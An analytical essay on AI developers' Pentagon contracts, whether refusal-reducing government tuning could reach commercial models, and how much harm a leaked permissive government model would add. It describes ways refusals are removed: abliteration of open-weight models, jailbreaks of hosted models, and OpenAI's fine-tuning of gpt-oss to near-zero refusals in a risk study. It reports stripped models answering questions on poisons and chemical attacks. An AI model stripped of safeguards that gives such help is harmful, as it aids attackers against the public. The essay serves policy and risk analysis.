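Engineers who work on a government model learn which refusals get in the way and how to remove them, and can use that knowledge in their next project. Contract documents that The Intercept obtained show that the Pentagon and the developers planned to share knowledge with each other. An "information sharing" provision in all four 2025 contracts allows Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to receive "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases", along with briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading.

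The contracts also anticipate "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Under OpenAI's February 27 amendment, the company will place engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the companies were "far more closely integrated into DOD AI development than previously understood".

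That is a fair reading of the documents, but they are weak evidence that government tuning carried over into public products. The published language does not limit "development / release of technologies" to government versions, and "frontier AI models" could mean the models that everyone uses or only the prototypes that the Pentagon was paying for. The contracts permit the companies to receive military test data, but they do not show that any company received it or used it on a commercial model. The "refinement" also need not concern refusals, since a military benchmark might measure how accurately a model translates.

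A benchmark could influence a commercial model without anyone training on it. If a developer ran every new general model through a military test that counted refusals as wrong answers, a model would score better by refusing less. The developer's engineers would have a reason to reduce those refusals before they made a government version. Keeping the test away from the team that builds the general model would remove this incentive, but the developer would take longer to find out whether the model suited an important customer.

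OpenAI's account is also ambiguous. OpenAI wrote that its safety and alignment researchers would be involved in the Pentagon deployment and would "help improve systems over time". These systems might be only the filters on that deployment. If they include OpenAI's general models, work on the deployment could also make those models safer, because researchers who see how officials misuse a model may learn to prevent the same misuse elsewhere.

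Secrecy rules bar an engineer who has read classified prompts from copying them into a training set. But an engineer who returns to commercial work will probably remember that a certain kind of example teaches a model to stop refusing. A developer could assign separate staff to government work, but its commercial teams would then miss lessons that would help ordinary users.

### What a contract can forbid

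GSA has tried to block several of these channels in its rules for AI suppliers. The March 2026 draft that demanded a license for any lawful purpose also barred suppliers from using government data to train or improve models for other customers. The draft counted both prompts and the model's answers as government data, so the ban would have covered distillation. It also reserved models fine-tuned for the government for the government's exclusive use and required suppliers to delete them when the contract ended, which would have prevented a supplier from merging their weights into a commercial product.

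The draft allowed some reuse. It did not cover work that a supplier had developed independently, without the government's confidential information or specifications, so a reward model built for general use would probably have been exempt. An official could also authorize other uses in writing. GSA wanted to protect the government's data and investment, so an official might not object to a supplier reusing a set of examples that looked harmless but also taught a model to refuse less.

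GSA's June revision kept the ban on using government data for training or commercial purposes, according to a summary by PubKGroup. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) note in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that GSA's requirements also reach model developers with no direct government contract. But the Pentagon negotiated its own contracts, and the released versions are too heavily redacted to establish whether they contain a similar ban.

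### What outsiders could observe

Neither the contract documents nor the developers' published accounts describe a case in which government tuning reached a commercial model. A developer would have little reason to announce one, and might not know it had happened. Outsiders could look for signs by asking each public release the same military questions and checking whether refusals fell after the 2025 contracts. The questions would have to stay the same because refusal rates in published military tests range from under 2 percent in *ARMOR 2025* (2026) to 98.2 percent in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026).

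A decline in a commercial model's refusals would not prove that government tuning caused it, because developers also try to reduce false refusals for ordinary users. That effort helps both a novelist and an officer who ask how a sniper works. Developers also change their filters and policies for commercial reasons.

A better test would compare military questions with equally sensitive civilian ones. Suppose a developer's old model refused 40 percent of both kinds, and its new model refuses 20 percent of the military questions and 25 percent of the civilian ones. Of the 20-point decline on military questions, 15 points are general and only 5 are specific to military subjects. With 500 questions of each kind and independent samples, the margin of error on that 5-point difference is about 8 points, so it could easily be chance. Even a much larger difference might only reflect the developer's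 response to complaints about refusals from veterans and historians.

An unusual habit would be stronger evidence than a lower refusal rate. If a public chatbot began adding classification markings to its answers, or complied more readily when a prompt imitated a military system's instructions, government training data would be a plausible explanation, though the chatbot could also have learned such habits from public military documents. Finding the cause would require searching the training data and testing the reward models, as OpenAI did for the goblins. Outside researchers cannot do that unless the developer gives them access.

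## What a leaked government model adds to what attackers already have

However a permissive government variant spreads, the harm depends on what the people who get it could have done without it. Someone who already has an uncensored model nearly as good would gain little from a stolen one.

### Marginal harm

*Marginal harm* is the harm that a leaked model enables beyond what its users could have done with their best alternative. The idea comes from the debate over open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much such models add to the misuse already possible with closed models and older tools, such as web search. They reviewed seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that earlier studies had mostly failed to measure this added harm.

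In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the Commerce Department's NTIA called a risk from open weights marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed weights, the risk from other technology, and the risk from weights that are already public. NTIA also warned that the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to release another, and that evidence of a danger may appear only after a model that poses it is already out.

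For a leak, a simple formula captures most of the idea:

extra successes = actors × (monthly success rate with the leaked model − monthly success rate with the best alternative) × months until a public model catches up

Suppose 100 criminals get a leaked model, and each has a 1.0 percent chance per month of carrying out an attack with it. With the best alternative, each would have a 0.8 percent chance. If a public model matches the leaked one after four months, the leak causes 100 × (0.010 − 0.008) × 4 = 0.8 extra attacks on average. Counting every attack made with the leaked model would give 100 × 0.010 × 4 = 4, which includes 3.2 attacks that would have happened anyway.

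The result depends heavily on how well the alternative works. If the alternative gave the criminals only a 0.1 percent chance, the leak would cause 3.6 extra successes. The formula assumes the leaked model's lead stays constant until it disappears. If the lead shrank steadily over the four months, the 0.8 would fall to about 0.4. Nobody has measured these success rates for real attackers, so the formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for making predictions. It also leaves out how much damage each success does, which is far greater for an epidemic than for a stolen password.

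### Open-weight models without refusals

The most convenient alternative is an open-weight model with its refusals removed. One common method, *abliteration*, alters the weights directly and needs little computing power. In May 2026 the Financial Times used a free tool of this kind on Meta's Llama 3.3, which took less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), which republished the story. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. In tests with Alice, an AI safety group, a stripped version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

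The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, and that he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and downloads don't show how many people use the models or how many use them for crime. A separate count reported by WYSU (2026), a public radio station, also shows rapid growth, from about 600 abliterated models on Hugging Face in 2024 to over 6,000. A pilot test published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point examined how readily models help terrorists and found almost no safeguards left on abliterated models.

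The best evidence on military questions comes from EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes language models for soldiers. For its paper *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, published in March 2026, US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might ask and that a model would probably refuse. The 31 public models tested answered between 1.5 percent (OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano) and 66.7 percent (DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model) of the questions. EdgeRunner's own military model, tuned from OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b, answered only 3.0 percent. After abliteration it answered 69.5 percent, and its scores on other military tasks fell by about 2 percent on average.

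Removing the remaining refusals was more expensive. To reach an answer rate of about 93 percent, EdgeRunner had to accept a loss of about 14 percent on the military tasks. A stripped version of Gemma 3 that someone else had made answered 95.5 percent of the questions, but it scored 12.3 percent lower on general tests and 27.8 percent lower on a set of very hard science questions. The company concluded that a good military model should never learn the refusals in the first place. (That is also the kind of model it would like to sell.)

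These answer rates show how willing a model is to answer, not whether its answers are correct. Even so, an unmodified DeepSeek R1 answered two-thirds of the questions, almost as many as the stripped military model, so someone who mainly wants a model that will discuss warfare can already download one.

### Jailbroken hosted models

A jailbreak gives an attacker the abilities of the best hosted model, but only while it works. Publicly available jailbreaks seem fairly weak. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried 30 of them on each of several models and kept the most effective. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that even the best jailbreak often reduced the detail in answers from GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The American models in the test answered fewer sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2 did, with or without a jailbreak.

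According to the Financial Times, technically capable groups have bypassed the safeguards of the most advanced closed models. But a developer that learns of a jailbreak can respond within weeks, as Anthropic did when it trained a new filter for Fable 5. The developer can also close the attacker's account and give the logs to the police.

An attacker therefore has to choose between a more capable hosted model that is monitored and a somewhat weaker open-weight model that is private. For a long campaign, the open-weight model is probably the better choice, and how much weaker it is largely determines how much harm a leak adds.

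### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Several groups measure this disadvantage as a lag, the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that does about as well. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average lag of around three months in October 2025. Epoch AI calculated an average of four months for January to May 2026.

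Estimates of the lag are slightly longer for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, found in July 2026 that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The institute thought its tests slightly underestimated the models because it had not tried to get the best possible performance from them.

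| Who measured it | When | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) found a lag of 4 to 6 months on published tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, across 17 sets of test questions. One likely reason is that published questions end up in training data, which raises scores without making the model more useful. CAISI found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2. Its developer, Z.ai, placed its programming ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a private CAISI test the model did significantly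 worse than the older Opus 4.6.

How long a leaked model stays ahead of open-weight models depends on its age as well as on how far they lag. If open-weight models are six months behind and the government variant was four months old when it leaked, its lead should last about two more months. A variant that had been in service for a year would probably already be weaker than the best public model. Classified networks do not always run the newest models, because moving the military's work from one model to another takes months. But if an agency received a model before the public did, a leaked copy would have a longer lead.

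An average lag can also hide a sudden jump. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest improvements in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI did not claim to know whether open-weight models would match those gains after the usual lag.

### OpenAI's worst-case test and what followed

Open-weight models can be trained further after download, so comparing a leaked government model with the downloaded versions can understate what a determined attacker could already do. OpenAI tried to measure the worst case before it released the gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with good engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Using OpenAI's own training methods, the researchers brought the larger model's refusals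 of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its other abilities, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

The biology training helped considerably, partly because the model no longer refused. The trained model was still weaker than o3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. On a set of outside tests, it was about equal to o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The hacking training made little difference, because the original model never refused these tasks and mostly failed for lack of general skill. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High", the level at which OpenAI requires stronger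 safeguards.

OpenAI decided that the marginal risk was small and released the models. It had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it published enough detail for others to judge it. The comparison probably overstated the marginal risk, since OpenAI gave this extra training to its own model but not to its rivals'.

Wallace and colleagues also pointed out that the method could miss a series of releases that each add only a little to the last but together bring public models to a dangerous level. Something like this has happened since. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. By April 2026, an open-weight Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, had reached 151.6. The 2025 study judged that every model it tested was well below the High level in cybersecurity. A year later, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks so selected security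 partners could test it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026).

Each of these releases reduced the marginal harm of a future leak by improving what attackers could use without it. This doesn't make attacks any less harmful, and the marginal harm can be small even when attackers can already do serious damage.

### What a leaked copy would have that the alternatives lack

A stolen frontier model would combine the advantages of both alternatives. It would be about as capable as the best hosted model, and its user could run it privately, with no filters, account bans or logs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank for 12.8 percent of the questions that EdgeRunner's veterans wrote, presumably because of a filter that a stolen copy would not have.

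CAISI's cyber tests give a rough idea of what a leaked copy could do, because the agency tested the American models with their developers' outer safeguards switched off. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent. CAISI left the trained refusals in place, so a thief who removed them might do slightly better.

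Someone using a hosted model may hesitate to try something a hundred times, because repeated attempts attract attention. With a private copy, a failed attempt uses only electricity and time. However, any open-weight model offers the same privacy, so a leaked government model adds to the harm attackers can do only through abilities that open-weight models lack.

### Secrets in the weights

Some government models might contain secret information that no public model has. Language models can reproduce passages from their training data, especially passages that appeared many times. If an agency fine-tuned a model on secret reports, someone with the weights might be able to recover parts of them by prompting it. In 2024, NTIA warned that future models trained on confidential data relevant to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons might disclose that data.

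If a leaked model contains secrets, attackers usually have no substitute for them, because no open-weight model includes the information in a classified report. Improvements in public models' abilities, such as mathematics, do not make a secret less valuable, so the advantage lasts until the information becomes outdated or public. That could take days for a patrol schedule and decades for a weapon design.

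It is unclear whether any deployed variant contains secrets. Anthropic says it fine-tuned Claude Gov to handle classified material, but it could have done this with realistic, invented documents. The risk is greater when an agency tunes a model itself, as Meta allows governments to do with Llama. Many government systems probably give the model secret documents only while it answers a question, which does not store them in its weights. A copy of such a model would contain no secrets, though stolen logs might.

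Recovering secrets from weights is also a poor way to spy. The spy has to guess what to ask and cannot easily tell whether an answer comes from the training data or is made up. A spy who can reach the weights may be able to take the original reports instead. The weights would be more useful than the reports if an agency had trained the model on files from many offices and no single employee could open them all.

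EdgeRunner goes further and argues that the state should protect any effective military model, even one trained only on public data, presumably because a model can gather scattered facts into useful advice. That could plausibly help a poorly funded militia, but a foreign army could do the same work with its own staff and the same public manuals.

### Computing cost and age

Not everyone who gets a leaked model could run it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk of deliberate misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, publishes such models and so has a reason to stress this, but the models' memory requirements support the point. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, so it needs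 at least eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each.

If each chip rents for $3 an hour (an assumed price), the eight cost $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month. That would deter a hobbyist but not a ransomware gang. A gang could also run one copy and sell access to it, so more people could use the model without having their own chips. But the police could find that service and shut it down.

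The largest open-weight models are similarly hard to run, but open-weight models also come in small sizes. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A criminal without access to a data center may therefore be better off waiting for a small public model than trying to run a huge stolen one.

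The harm is also limited because a stolen model becomes outdated. The thief can tune the copy or give it better software tools, but keeping up with new releases would take a developer's resources. The copy is most useful in the first months after the theft, when it is also hardest to run unnoticed because investigators are looking for it.

### A permissive copy compared with an ordinary one

Nearly everything in the comparison so far also applies to a stolen copy of the developer's ordinary model. That copy would still have its trained refusals, but *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that a little fine-tuning is often enough to remove them. It also found that the difference between what a model will do with and without its safety training often grows with the model's size.

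The permissive tuning mainly saves the thief time. If a stolen model keeps its lead for four months and removing the refusals takes a week, a copy that came without refusals would be useful for about 6 percent longer. If the thief publishes the weights, the difference might be even smaller, because someone else would probably remove the refusals and post that version. However, a model that fills eight chips is harder to modify than Gemma 4.

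A leaked government model may also keep quality that attackers would lose by removing refusals themselves. Quick methods of removing refusals can damage a model, as EdgeRunner found, and Wallace and colleagues avoided the damage only by using training methods that few criminals have. A developer's own permissive variant should not have this damage. It might also be better at military or intelligence work, which could matter more to a foreign agency than the lack of refusals.

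Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the original training data would limit both copies, if it worked. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model without that reduction. A government customer may also need the knowledge that the developer would leave out.

Permissive tuning matters much more when access leaks than when weights do. An outsider with a borrowed login cannot retrain a hosted model, so its refusals remain an obstacle. A permissive variant gives the outsider answers that the public model would refuse to provide. The main concerns should therefore be the theft of any frontier model's weights and the theft of logins to permissive models.

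### Whether the addition is small or large

People who think a leak would add little can point to the thousands of stripped models, the short lag and the 2025 gpt-oss study. On this view, a stolen government model would be one more option among many and would soon be out of date. NTIA made a related argument in 2024, that hackers may not want to spend time and money changing methods that already work.

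The opposing view is that averages hide the few abilities that matter most. A model that can do something no public model can do differs in kind from one that is slightly better at everything, even if its lead lasts only a few months. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how much open-weight models add to the risk from closed ones as still unclear. How much leaked models add is also uncertain and seems to vary by field.

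**Cyberattacks** offer the strongest case that a leaked government model would add a lot to what attackers already have. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release as an open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on ExploitBench's 41 flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The best closed models achieved it on 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

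A score of zero out of 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 percent, still far below 49 percent. If real attacks showed even part of this difference, a leak to a few capable groups could do more harm than a leak to many weak ones. For example, if 20 groups each had a 5 percent monthly chance of a serious attack using the leaked model, a 1 percent chance with the best alternative, and a six-month lead, the leak would cause 20 × 0.04 × 6 = 4.8 extra attacks. That is six times as many as in the first example, with one-fifth as many actors.

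Public models have since improved. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Attacking a flaw that has a published fix is easier than finding an unknown one, because the fix reveals where the flaw is. But the ability is still cheap and useful to criminals, and its public availability reduces what a stolen model would add.

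The test results also exaggerate the danger in one respect, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while real companies usually have some of both. Defenders can use the same models. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this argument overstated because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change tactics in a week.

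Papadatos seems right about hospitals, and a leak would make the problem worse. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. A leaked frontier model would take that time away without warning, particularly if the thief kept quiet. In this field, a leak could add a lot to what attackers already have, but mostly in the first few months.

In biology, a leak would probably make a successful attack only slightly more likely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that models already help so much with information that tests can barely measure further gains, and that they help substantially with design. They help little with carrying out the whole process, from planning to a usable weapon, though that effect is uncertain and newer models do not always help more than older ones. If laboratory work is the hard part, a better source of information does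 not add much.

Some public models already answer sensitive biology questions, as CAISI found with GLM-5.2, and on some knowledge tests they score nearly as high as closed models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and that rival open-weight models did about as well.

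Even a small probability matters, because one successful attack could kill a great many people. An added 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people amounts to 100 expected deaths. The estimate could also rise quickly if a new model were much better at guiding beginners through laboratory work. In July 2025, OpenAI already treated its ChatGPT Agent as High risk in biology, a level it defines as giving beginners meaningful help with known threats. A leaked successor without filters would be more concerning than the averages suggest.

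A leaked model would add the least to **surveillance**. An agency that wants to monitor a population mainly needs data, such as camera footage, phone records and messages, which models don't supply. Public models can already translate and summarize text, and their refusals are easy to remove. Price also matters for a large operation. At advertised rates, AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 a run with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek did worse at hacking, but it might be good enough to sort millions of messages at about a seventieth of the price.

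A permissive variant might still help a foreign intelligence service if its tuning made it unusually good at connecting fragments from many reports. But the countries most likely to use such a model against their own citizens either have capable models already or can download Chinese ones. In a democracy, a police force that wants to search everyone's location records can already find a model to do it, but the law or a contract usually prevents the search.
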